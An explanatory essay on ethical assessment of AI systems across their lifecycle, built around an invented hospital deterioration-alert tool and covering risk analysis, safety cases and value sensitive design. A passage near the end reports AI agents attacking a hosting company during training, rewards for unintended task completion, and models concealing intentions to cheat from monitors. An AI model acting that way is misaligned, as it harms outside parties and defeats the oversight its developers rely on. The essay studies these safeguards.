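# Ethical assessment across the AI lifecycle and the feedback gap between operators and designers

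## Designers, operators and the AI lifecycle

An ethical assessment of an AI system examines whether the system is safe and fair, respects privacy, and lets people challenge its results. AI systems usually change after release. Their makers retrain and update them, users find new purposes for them, and the places where they run change too. One careful review before release may therefore become outdated, though it can stay valid for years if a product and its use stay the same. For this reason, researchers and regulators have turned to assessment across the *lifecycle*, meaning the stages from first idea through design, training, testing, release, use and modification to retirement.

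Ethical assessment across the AI lifecycle depends on people who seldom work together. The nurses, clerks or analysts who run a system see its failures first. The engineers and managers who could redesign it often work for another company and may hear of those failures late or never.

### The alert tool and its stages

The *alert tool* is an invented example. A software company sells hospitals a model that reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results every hour and scores the chance of serious deterioration within a day. When the score passes a threshold, the tool sends a warning to the nurse's phone. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a similar real model, COMPOSER, which warns nurses in two San Diego emergency departments of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

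| Stage | What someone must decide about the alert tool | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Whether hospitals need a warning model at all | Company managers |
| Design | What counts as "deterioration", and what data the model reads | The company's product team and its medical advisers |
| Training | Which hospitals' past records the model learns from | The company's data scientists |
| Testing | How many missed patients and false alarms are tolerable | The company's test team |
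| Release | Which wards get the tool, where to set the threshold, who must respond | Hospital managers and the hospital's IT staff |
| Use | Whether to go to the bedside, call a doctor or dismiss the warning | Nurses and doctors |
| Modification | When to retrain the model, and whether to accept an update | The company's engineers and the hospital's IT staff |
| Retirement | When to switch the tool off, and what replaces it | Hospital managers, or the company if it ends support |

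Official lists of lifecycle phases look much the same. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024), an intergovernmental standard, lists seven phases from planning to decommissioning and states that they often repeat and need not occur in order. The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard *Information technology* (2022) puts "continuous validation" and "re-evaluation" between operation and retirement.

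People do not always mean the same thing by "lifecycle". In *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues report that engineers mean a broadly linear sequence of stages, which helps them decide where each test belongs. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists more often mean a continuing interaction between a technology and the institutions around it, with no fixed order.

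The alert tool gives some support to both meanings. Suppose the product team counts a patient as having deteriorated if staff moved that patient to intensive care. A hospital short of intensive-care beds moves fewer patients, so its records show some very sick people as stable, and the model is trained on those records. The team chose this definition at the design stage, when a reviewer could have questioned it. Years later, the tool fails to warn staff about a patient on a ward where nobody knows about that choice.

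### Four roles, and what goes missing between them

*Designers* are the people who decide how a system is built or changed. *Integrators* fit a model into a workplace. For the alert tool, they are the hospital's IT staff and the senior nurses who write the response rules. *Operators* are the people or organisations that run the system or rely on it, here the hospital and its nurses. *Affected people* experience the system's effects, and NIST's *Appendix A*, part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, notes that they do not necessarily interact with the system. A patient may never learn that the alert tool exists. One person can hold two roles, as when an IT specialist acts as a designer by raising the warning threshold.

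The EU AI Act divides these roles differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The Act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers, distributors and others, so a company that is an operator under the Act may be the designer in the sense used here.

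Information can be lost at every handover. Suppose the company trained the alert tool mostly on records from large city hospitals and mentions this deep in the manual. The IT staff of a small rural hospital have two weeks to install the tool, and they give nurses a one-page guide that leaves this out. A nurse who sees a score of 81 then has no way to know that the tool's scores are less reliable on her ward.

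Knowledge also fails to pass from operators back to designers. Within a month the nurses notice that the tool sends a warning for almost every patient who comes back from dialysis, because the treatment temporarily lowers blood pressure. They learn to dismiss those warnings, and the software logs each dismissal without a reason. The ward manager takes the log for a sign of carelessness, and the company, if it receives the log, sees only a falling response rate. Relatives have no form for reporting what they notice, even when a daughter sees that her father is not himself hours before the tool sends any warning.

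*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that integrators are the neglected part of the chain between developers and users. The paper examines AI systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. Integrators must tell developers how people will use the system and teach users how to interpret its output, and the two groups may understand little of each other's work. Integrators who do this well go unnoticed. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error and overlook the connection between design and use. Differences in rank make matters worse, since a contractor in a temporary post may keep quiet in front of a general.

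This argument rests on concepts and military history and doesn't measure how often information is lost. Hospital wards also differ from war cabinets, since nurses usually find out within a day whether a warning was right, whereas nobody can rerun a decision to start a war to check it. The structure still applies, because what a nurse knows must pass through people in her own organisation and then through another organisation before anyone can redesign the tool. NIST adds that technology from an outside supplier may be opaque to the buyer, and that the two may not tolerate the same level of risk.

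### The feedback gap and the data loop

The *feedback gap* occurs when what operators and affected people learn while a system is in use either doesn't reach its designers or reaches them but doesn't lead to a change. For example, the company may never hear about the dialysis patients, or it may add the complaint to a list of four hundred requests and leave the tool as it was.

Writers on machine learning use similar words for a different process, the *self-reinforcing data loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data on which engineers later train it. Elokda (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, gives the example of a prediction system that repeatedly sends police to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the actual crime rate there. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a medical example, a test that predicts recovery from recordings of brain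 activity. If doctors scale back treatment after the test wrongly predicts a poor recovery, the patient does badly and the prediction looks correct. The error then enters the data that engineers use to refine the test.

Elokda finds that some data loops reduce bias rather than reinforce errors. A loop can also make a good model look bad. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours, staff give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure holds. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk. A new model trained on such records may learn to score these patients as safe, when they stayed stable because the warning prompted treatment.

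*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that engineers need recent data from care given without the model. It considers the alternative, recording what staff did after each prediction, impractical in most British healthcare settings. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes a hospital tool called Sepsis Watch, leaves how to handle feedback loops in retraining to future work.

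A data loop can run without designers and operators talking to each other. The company behind the alert tool could receive every patient's outcome each night and still know nothing about dialysis. The outcomes also cannot replace what nurses know. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep separating high-risk from low-risk patients as well as before while its use harms patients, and that a decline in this ability may be a sign of benefit. To tell whether the model is helping or harming, a designer has to learn from operators what staff did when the warning came.

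### Bainbridge's argument

Researchers studied the distance between designers and operators long before machine learning reached hospitals. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. She found two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. The second is that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result is "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support the person who must do them.

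Operators still have two kinds of task, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators on manual control would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out. An operator who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and has to act when something unusual has happened.

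Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. More fundamentally, if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is not qualified to judge those decisions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that supervisors without skill would not know what to look for.

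The alert tool is an alarm, so the problems with alarms apply to it directly. The company has automated the recognition of typical deterioration, but nurses must still notice atypical patients who trigger no warning and decide which warnings to ignore. Bainbridge's point about fading skill applies less well, because nurses still wash, feed and talk to their patients rather than working from a control room. Her paper is also a short argument that draws on other people's studies. On the first irony, she conceded that people with figures on designer error were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

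Still, her argument explains why the feedback gap matters. If operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, they gain their experience where designers understood the work least. By coping with problems, they may also hide them from designers. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, recalls a 1987 study of technicians who used an early AI program to diagnose faults. The technicians had to fill gaps in vague instructions, guess the purpose of the program's actions, and correct it when it went off course. A designer who saw only the finished repairs would have learned little of this.

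### Terms for what an assessment looks for

An *ethical principle* is a broad statement of value, such as fairness or privacy. Schraagen cites a review of 84 documents containing AI ethics principles and guidelines, in which transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy came up most often. He grants that critics have some reason to call such principles too abstract to be practical. An *ethical requirement* is a testable demand on a system, derived from a value. For the alert tool, one requirement might be that the share of deteriorating patients it misses must not differ by more than two percentage points between women and men.

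The EU AI Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its definitions do not include *hazard*, a state of the whole system that leads to harm if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A hospital ward where nurses have stopped answering an AI tool's warnings is in a hazardous state, although no part of the tool has broken. The harm occurs only when a patient deteriorates on a night when nobody looks in.

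An *adaptive system* changes its behaviour after release, through retraining, updates or learning during use. *Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in what the right output is, that makes earlier test results a poor guide to current performance. It can make a model less accurate even if nobody has changed the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes simulations of sepsis prediction in which retrained models outperformed fixed ones during sudden shifts such as the COVID-19 pandemic. *Opacity* means that people cannot tell from a model's inner workings why it produced an output.

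### Five views and two questions

There are five main views on how to keep assessment in step with systems like these. Some risk analysts would extend established engineering methods, which list what can go wrong and rank it by likelihood and severity, to ethical harms. Advocates of ethics by design would turn values into requirements at the start that designers must meet, as they do limits on cost or speed. System-safety engineers search for hazards in the control actions and feedback that connect designers, operators and machines, as well as in broken parts. Proponents of continuous ethical assessment would repeat the review on a schedule and after set events for as long as the system runs. Supporters of staged release would give a system to more users in steps, monitor each step, and withdraw it if the results are bad.

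They differ on two questions. The first is whether anyone can assess a model that is opaque and keeps changing. If not, the analysis and requirements that designers settle before release are much less effective. The second is whether findings from use reach designers and lead them to change the system. Repeated reviews and staged releases can produce many findings, but these protect people only if someone with the power to change the system learns of them and acts.

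## The case for extending established risk analysis, and where it falls short

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades analysing machines whose failure can kill people. Some risk analysts would apply the same methods to AI and change them only where necessary. These methods require a team to write down what could go wrong, give evidence that each danger is unlikely or tolerable, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

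*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes how one of these methods, probabilistic risk assessment, gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear plants, chemical factories and waste management. The method is useful when a kind of disaster has happened too rarely for engineers to estimate its likelihood from past cases. Reactor meltdowns are rare, for example, but pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, and from those they can calculate the chance of a meltdown. Many of the harms that people fear from AI also have no past cases from which to estimate their likelihood.

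Risk analysis is only part of why flying is safe. Accident investigation, licensing and pilot training also contribute, so an AI company that copied only the analysis could not expect the same safety record.

### Systems engineering for AI

Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, argue that calls for new approaches to military AI often overlook systems engineering, the discipline of designing, integrating and managing a system over its whole life. They count an aircraft's designers, regulators, maintainers and pilots as parts of the system, because the aircraft cannot operate without them. They see AI systems as complex systems of the same kind and argue that existing systems engineering processes apply to them too.

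Their model has four stages: planning, design, development and deployment. At each stage a team checks the legal and policy requirements, works out what training and support people need, and updates the risk assessment. The team must also document who is responsible for each task. For the alert tool, a specific person at the company and another at the hospital would have to revise the risk assessment when a new version of the model arrived.

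Assaad and Hepworth apply the model to a hypothetical command system that links drones, ground vehicles and crewed platforms. During development, the team tests each platform alone and then all of them together, since platforms that work separately may fail in combination. After deployment, the team writes new risk assessments for each operating environment, and maintenance may include recertifying a model to account for drift. The example gives good reason to think the tasks fit AI, but a hypothetical system can't show that they reduce harm. The deployment tasks cover upkeep, staff qualifications and local risks, but none involves sending what operators learn back to the design team.

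The model also leaves out ethics, which Assaad and Hepworth consider too broad and subjective to define in this context. Anyone who wants to use the model to address unfair treatment or loss of privacy must first express those harms in terms that a risk assessment can handle.

### How the methods work

The *V-model* is a plan that matches each test to a design decision. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, first establishing what users need, then turning this into requirements for the whole system, and then specifying each part. They build the parts at the bottom. On the way up the right arm, they test each part against its specification, then the parts together, then the whole system against its requirements. Finally, they check with users that the result meets the original need.

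For the alert tool, a test near the bottom might check that the software reads a potassium result in the right units. The test at the top checks whether nurses on a working ward reach deteriorating patients sooner. If only the top test fails, the engineers should suspect the requirements, such as the decision to count only transfers to intensive care as deterioration.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* starts from the parts. A team lists each part, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the system as a whole. In a common version, the team scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the highest products first. These are invented scores for the alert tool:

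| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory link | Results arrive three hours late | The score relies on old values | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Phone network | The warning does not arrive | The nurse does not know of the danger | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Blood-pressure cuff | Reads too low | False warning | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
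| Model | Scores a patient too low | No warning | 9 | ? | ? | ? |

The scores are ranks rather than measurements, so multiplying them can give misleading results. A failed phone network, which could lead to a death, scores only slightly higher than a faulty cuff, which wastes a nurse's time. A sensible team reviews every failure with a high severity score, even if its product is low.

A *fault tree* starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that a patient deteriorates and no nurse comes. This happens only if no warning reaches the nurse and the nurse does not notice the deterioration unaided, so the analyst joins these two causes with an AND gate. The warning fails if the model scores the patient too low or the phone link breaks, so an OR gate joins those two. If the model scores 5 in 100 deteriorating patients too low, the link fails for 1 more, and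 nurses working unaided overlook 20 in 100, the analyst multiplies 6% by 20% and expects 1.2 in 100 deteriorating patients to go unattended.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* combines such trees to model whole accidents. The analyst picks an event that could start an accident, such as a network outage, and works through the safeguards in order. The sequence of events branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works or fails. The analyst takes the probability of each branch from the fault trees and estimates the severity of the outcome at the end of each path.

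Say the hospital's network fails four times a year. The backup fails to start in 1 out of 10 outages. In 1 out of 5 of those cases, nurses also fail to return to hourly rounds, and when both fail, a patient deteriorates before the network recovers in 1 out of 4 cases. Multiplying these figures gives 0.02 events a year, or one every fifty years. The analyst does the same for other starting events, adds up the results and states how uncertain they are. Managers can then compare remedies. For example, a backup that failed half as often would halve this particular risk.

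The result of a risk analysis depends on who supplies the numbers. In his 1986 appendix to the official report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Two of the 135 shuttle missions eventually flown ended in the loss of the crew.

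### What the methods assume

An analyst can only score failures that somebody has thought of. The last row of the table, in which the model "scores a patient too low", covers many different faults. The model may do this when a patient takes beta-blockers, which hold the pulse down, or when a busy nurse enters readings late. The team can add rows for these faults but cannot know how many others are missing, and the statistical limits of testing leave the rarest faults undetected.

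Developers of much larger systems have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff observed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The incident supports both sides of the argument, because the list of anticipated failures was incomplete when use began, but the company could extend it once people had seen the new ones.

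The methods also depend on engineers being able to break a system into components. Wisakanto and colleagues compare AI with a power grid, where an analyst can map the generators, lines and transformers and their connections, then combine their failure rates. This also works for traditional software with well-defined modules, but it doesn't work well for neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, despite research into their inner workings.

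Sculley and colleagues at Google described a practical consequence in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which they called the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs together, so changing, adding or removing one input can alter the weight the model gives to all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect.

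Suppose the hospital buys a new laboratory machine that reports slightly higher lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The company retrains the alert tool on the new readings. The tool then relies less on lactate and more on pulse, and its scores for patients on beta-blockers become less accurate, although nothing about those patients has changed. The company therefore has to test the scores for every group of patients again, whereas an engineer who replaces a valve in a pump can usually test only the valve and its connections.

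The principle comes from engineering experience and does not imply that every change has a large effect. Many updates alter only a few scores, but the company cannot tell whether a given update is one of them without retesting. Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping models separate where possible and watching for changes in their predictions.

Another assumption is that a system will keep behaving as it did when engineers measured it. A pump's average time between failures is useful because next year's pump resembles this year's. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that developers change AI models through new releases and *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model), and that some advanced systems may change themselves. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

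That comparison fits general-purpose models with access to tools better than it fits the alert tool. The alert tool's logic changes only when it is updated, and the hospital knows the date of each update, so the older methods need less adaptation. Its inputs still drift between updates, though.

Finally, the multiplication in the fault tree is correct only if nurses overlook patients equally often whether or not the tool has sent a warning. Nurses who have learned to trust the tool may look in less often while it is silent. If they overlook 50 in 100 patients instead of 20, the share of patients who deteriorate unattended rises from 1.2% to 3%, even though the model has not changed.

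Nuclear analysts call it *common-cause failure* when one event defeats several safeguards at once, and they include it in their estimates. In March 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which were meant to back one another up. With AI, dependence between safeguards is harder to find in advance because it can arise from human habits, and staff may not notice that they have begun to rely on the tool.

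### A risk estimate that goes out of date

These weaknesses can combine. Suppose the alert tool scores fourteen patients every hour, which makes about 10,000 assessments a month. Before release, testers find that 1% of assessments are wrong, counting both false alarms and missed deterioration. A trial on the ward shows that nurses catch 90% of the wrong ones. The calculation is:

errors that get past the nurses = assessments × share wrong × share of wrong assessments that nurses do not catch

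This gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 10 errors a month. The hospital's managers accept that figure and approve the tool.

A year later the ward has older patients and the new laboratory machine. The tool now gets 2% of assessments wrong. More false alarms have made nurses quicker to dismiss warnings, and staff shortages have made them slower to notice what the tool misses, so they catch only 70% of the errors. That leaves 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30, or 60 uncaught errors a month, six times the figure the managers approved.

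Checking only one of the two rates would miss much of the rise. If the company measured the tool again and assumed nurses were as alert as before, it would calculate 20 errors. If the hospital measured its nurses again and assumed the tool was unchanged, it would calculate 30. The company can best measure the tool's accuracy and the hospital can best observe its nurses, so a correct figure requires information from both.

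The catch rate can also fall even if nurses are as careful as before. Suppose they caught all 90 obvious errors among the original 100 and missed all 10 subtle ones. If an update added 100 more subtle errors, nurses would miss 110, but an analyst who reused the old 90% catch rate would expect them to miss 20.

People who favour the established methods can answer that this calculation is itself ordinary risk analysis. In their view, the formula is still correct, but its inputs are old and the assumption that the two rates do not affect each other is wrong. The remedy would be to record such assumptions, check them during use and repeat the calculation when they fail.

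### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues try to adapt the methods to general-purpose AI. Since a neural network has no useful list of parts, their analyst starts from *aspects* of the system. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. An analyst of the alert tool would ask what could follow from its ability to interrupt a nurse, as well as from a wrong score.

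The analyst then traces pathways in both directions between each aspect and possible harm in society. Analysis and testing inform each other. In one of the paper's examples, the analysis identifies ways an AI system might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, and tests supply data on which ones succeed.

For events without a history, they replace exact probabilities with coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook stores the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate and combines the estimates into a report card. This addresses a common weakness in AI evaluations, which often rest on unwritten assumptions. If the alert tool's record states that the estimate depends on nurses catching 90% of errors, a later reader at least knows to check that figure.

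Coarse bands discard useful information when errors can be counted. A band of 10 to 100 errors a month includes both the approved figure of 10 and the later figure of 60, so the sixfold rise would not show on the report card. Bands are reasonable for a catastrophe that has never happened, but a hospital that records its errors each month should use those counts.

The list of aspects makes the search for hazards more systematic but not complete, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. The analyst must still decide how large that buffer should be and which band each risk belongs in. Managers must decide whether the total is acceptable, since the report card is only one of the things they should consider.

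### Assurance that depends on upkeep

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the US Department of Defense that addresses stale results more directly. The process centres on an *assurance case*, a structured argument with evidence for a stated claim. The main claim is that throughout its lifecycle a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope.

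An assurance plan sets out how developers will prepare for assurance, establish it, and then maintain it for as long as the system is in service. Kapusta and colleagues hold that a declaration of assurance must depend on continued work to maintain it, including fresh validation at intervals or after particular events. Under such a plan, the alert tool would stay approved only while its accuracy and the nurses' catch rate were still being checked.

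The framework also combines separate reviews into one argument. In one example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and security testers look for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group considers that an attacker could place a misleading pattern in front of the robot's camera and cause a dangerous movement.

Risk analysis can also be extended to cover ethical harms. Kapusta and colleagues note that much of the existing literature on risk does not address harm without direct physical injury. They take their definitions from a US military safety standard but replace its list of harms with any undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the mission. An alert tool that overlooked women more often than men would therefore count as causing harm even if nobody could show that it had caused a particular patient's death.

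Even with a wider definition, people must still judge how severe such a harm is. A team that scores unfair treatment at 4 and a delayed diagnosis at 7 has made a moral judgement, which the subsequent arithmetic can hide. The framework also leaves the choice of risk method to the developer and relies on people agreeing on what counts as an unacceptable risk and as sufficient confidence. One of its aims is to get AI into military use faster, so there may be pressure to settle those questions quickly.

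### Safety cases that change during use

A *safety case* is an assurance case in which a developer argues from evidence that a particular deployment of a system would be safe enough, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Fault trees and test results can serve as evidence, so a safety case can include the older methods.

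In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI developers have adopted safety cases so far. They note that in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, work on a safety case starts during development and continues after deployment. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed that engineers keep revising the argument as operational data arrive.

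A safety case for the alert tool could include the claim that nurses catch at least 85% of its errors. A senior nurse would review patient records each month to check whether this is still true. If the rate fell to 70%, the claim would no longer hold, and the hospital would have to correct the problem or stop using the tool. This would keep the estimate from going out of date, provided that somebody carries out the review and has the power to act on it. People would still have to choose the 85% threshold and decide whether the smaller claims together support the main one.

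Sometimes a change invalidates the whole argument rather than one figure in it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, observed that models at the time lacked the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Tests of ability were therefore enough to argue that those harms would not occur. Once a model has the ability, its developer needs a different argument, for example that safeguards would stop the model.

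Another objection is that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum discussion, includes this warning. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

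In the forum discussion, Joshua Clymer expects safety cases to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly. This is plausible, but that benefit gives less protection to outsiders, who need to know whether a safety case's conclusion is true.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Some AI systems can cause harm before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear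 power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the technical measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing tasks in unintended ways and repeatedly attack their own containment systems to find gaps. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and run live monitoring that can pause training and alert a member of staff. These steps would help investigators establish what happened, which investigators using established risk analysis can take for granted when the failed part is a pump they can dismantle.

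According to thezvi's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include organisational measures: written dissents before a run, approval by senior leaders (the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist), audits, a statement of the remaining risks, and investigations after incidents. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers. The commentator also objects that an attempt at harmful behaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, and doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

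The September guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning and left out deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. It also no longer relied only on isolated test environments, and it was monitoring all internal uses of frontier models that involved tools. The evidence for these changes is OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI says that an internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the organisation that builds the models also judges the argument for their safety.

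OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. As with the nurses and the alert tool, the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. The company notes that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning includes an intention to cheat than when it omits it. A model that learned to conceal such intentions would weaken two layers at once, its own good behaviour and the monitoring meant to catch bad behaviour. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

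## Building ethical requirements into the design

Risk analysts need a design to examine, but advocates of ethics by design would start ethical review earlier, while the team is still deciding what the system must do. They argue that review takes the least effort and achieves the most at that point, because little other work depends on the team's choices yet.

The alert tool, for example, defines deterioration as transfer to intensive care. Before anyone has written code, the team can choose a better measure in a few meetings. After release, the company would have to relabel years of records, retrain and retest the model, and explain the new scores to nurses at each hospital. By then some patients may have died. Other flaws, such as a confusing message, remain easy to fix after release. The argument is strongest for choices that many others depend on, such as what the model predicts.

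Building ethical requirements into the design also assumes that designers can influence how a system affects people. Van de Poel (2024) states explicitly in *Design for values* that the ethical consequences of a technology depend on how people designed it as well as how they use it.

### Value sensitive design

The best-known method of this kind is *value sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life and divides the work into three kinds of investigation.

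In a *conceptual investigation*, the team works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Nurses are direct stakeholders in the alert tool because they use it, while patients are indirect stakeholders. In an *empirical investigation*, the team studies people through interviews, observation or experiments. It might find that nurses say they check every warning but ignore most of those that arrive during medicine rounds. In a *technical investigation*, the team examines the technology itself. For example, a phone that buzzes for every warning helps nurses respond quickly, while a screen at the nurses' station helps them concentrate.

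Friedman and colleagues intend teams to repeat these investigations, since a finding in one can change the conclusions of another. They illustrate this with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The researchers first identified five criteria for informed consent online. People must receive accurate information about benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, act without pressure, and have a clear chance to accept or refuse. The researchers then used these criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years. Both browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings.

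The researchers then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, so that a sidebar showed each new cookie in colour and users could click on it for details. While evaluating this design, they realised that people who face too many requests may stop paying attention and accept or refuse without thinking. Their definition of consent did not cover this problem, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Cookie banners can cause the same problem, as can alerts that make a nurse's phone buzz all night.

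The project showed that the method can work on mainstream software, but it concentrated on one central value, and the method's own developers carried it out. A company that must weigh several values against a launch date has a harder task.

### The IEEE 7000 process

In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published IEEE 7000-2021, a standard that turns similar ideas into a formal process organisations can use to address ethical concerns during system design. ISO, the international standards body, adopted it the following year.

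A team starts by describing the context of use: how the system will operate, who will use it or be affected by it, and how much control the organisation has over outside suppliers. For the alert tool, this description should cover a night shift on which two nurses look after 28 patients, since a response rule that works during the day may be impossible to follow then.

The team then looks for values by considering the system from several moral perspectives. It uses utilitarianism to identify benefits and harms, such as earlier treatment and broken sleep. It uses virtue ethics, which concerns character and habits, to consider whether nurses might become less observant. It uses duty ethics to identify obligations, such as telling patients that software is monitoring them. The team also considers the values of the local culture. It then groups the effects by value and ranks the groups.

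The team derives *ethical value requirements* from this ranking. These can be technical, such as showing the nurse which readings raised a score, or organisational, such as having a senior nurse review dismissed warnings each month. In the last step, risk-based design, the team works out what could defeat each requirement and chooses features or procedures to prevent it. For instance, if the phone's screen has room for only two readings, the designers may have to add a link to the full list. A simple threat analysis may be enough for a low-risk system, but a high-risk one needs a more detailed impact assessment.

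Throughout the process, the team records the value behind each requirement, so that an engineer who wants to remove the list of readings three years later can find out why it is there.

Value-based engineering, a practical version of the process, adds the principle that an organisation must be willing to abandon a system if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns. Without that willingness, the team could only adjust products that managers had already decided to sell. In 2024 Vienna's city government announced that it would use the approach to improve its web portal for residents. Such adoption is evidence of interest, but a team can follow every step and still build a harmful product.

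### From fairness to a number

The hardest step is turning a word such as "fairness" into something an engineer can test. Van de Poel's *values hierarchy* divides this step in two by placing norms between values and design requirements. Norms state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions one of his examples, housing for chickens. In EU law on laying hens, the value is animal welfare, the norm is that a hen should have enough room, and the requirement is at least 750 square centimetres of cage per hen.

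Before using the hierarchy, a team has to decide how it understands the value. Van de Poel illustrates this with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data. If it means that information should go only where people would find it appropriate, the designers must build in rules that let a doctor but not an employer see medical data.

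People also understand fairness in different ways. One view is that the alert tool should apply the same threshold to everyone. Another is that it should protect everyone equally well, which may require different thresholds for different groups. Suppose the company takes the second view. It also wants to protect nurses' concentration, so it draws up two hierarchies:

| Level | Fairness | Nurses' concentration |
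|---|---|---|
| Value | Patients deserve equal protection | Nurses must be able to concentrate on their work |
| Norm | The tool should recognise deterioration as reliably in women as in men | The tool should not interrupt nurses without good reason |
| Design requirement | The share of deteriorating patients missed differs by no more than two percentage points between women and men | A nurse receives no more than four false warnings in a twelve-hour shift |

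Engineers can also read a hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. If nobody can say why the alert tool updates its scores every hour, the interval may reflect only how often the laboratory's computer sends results.

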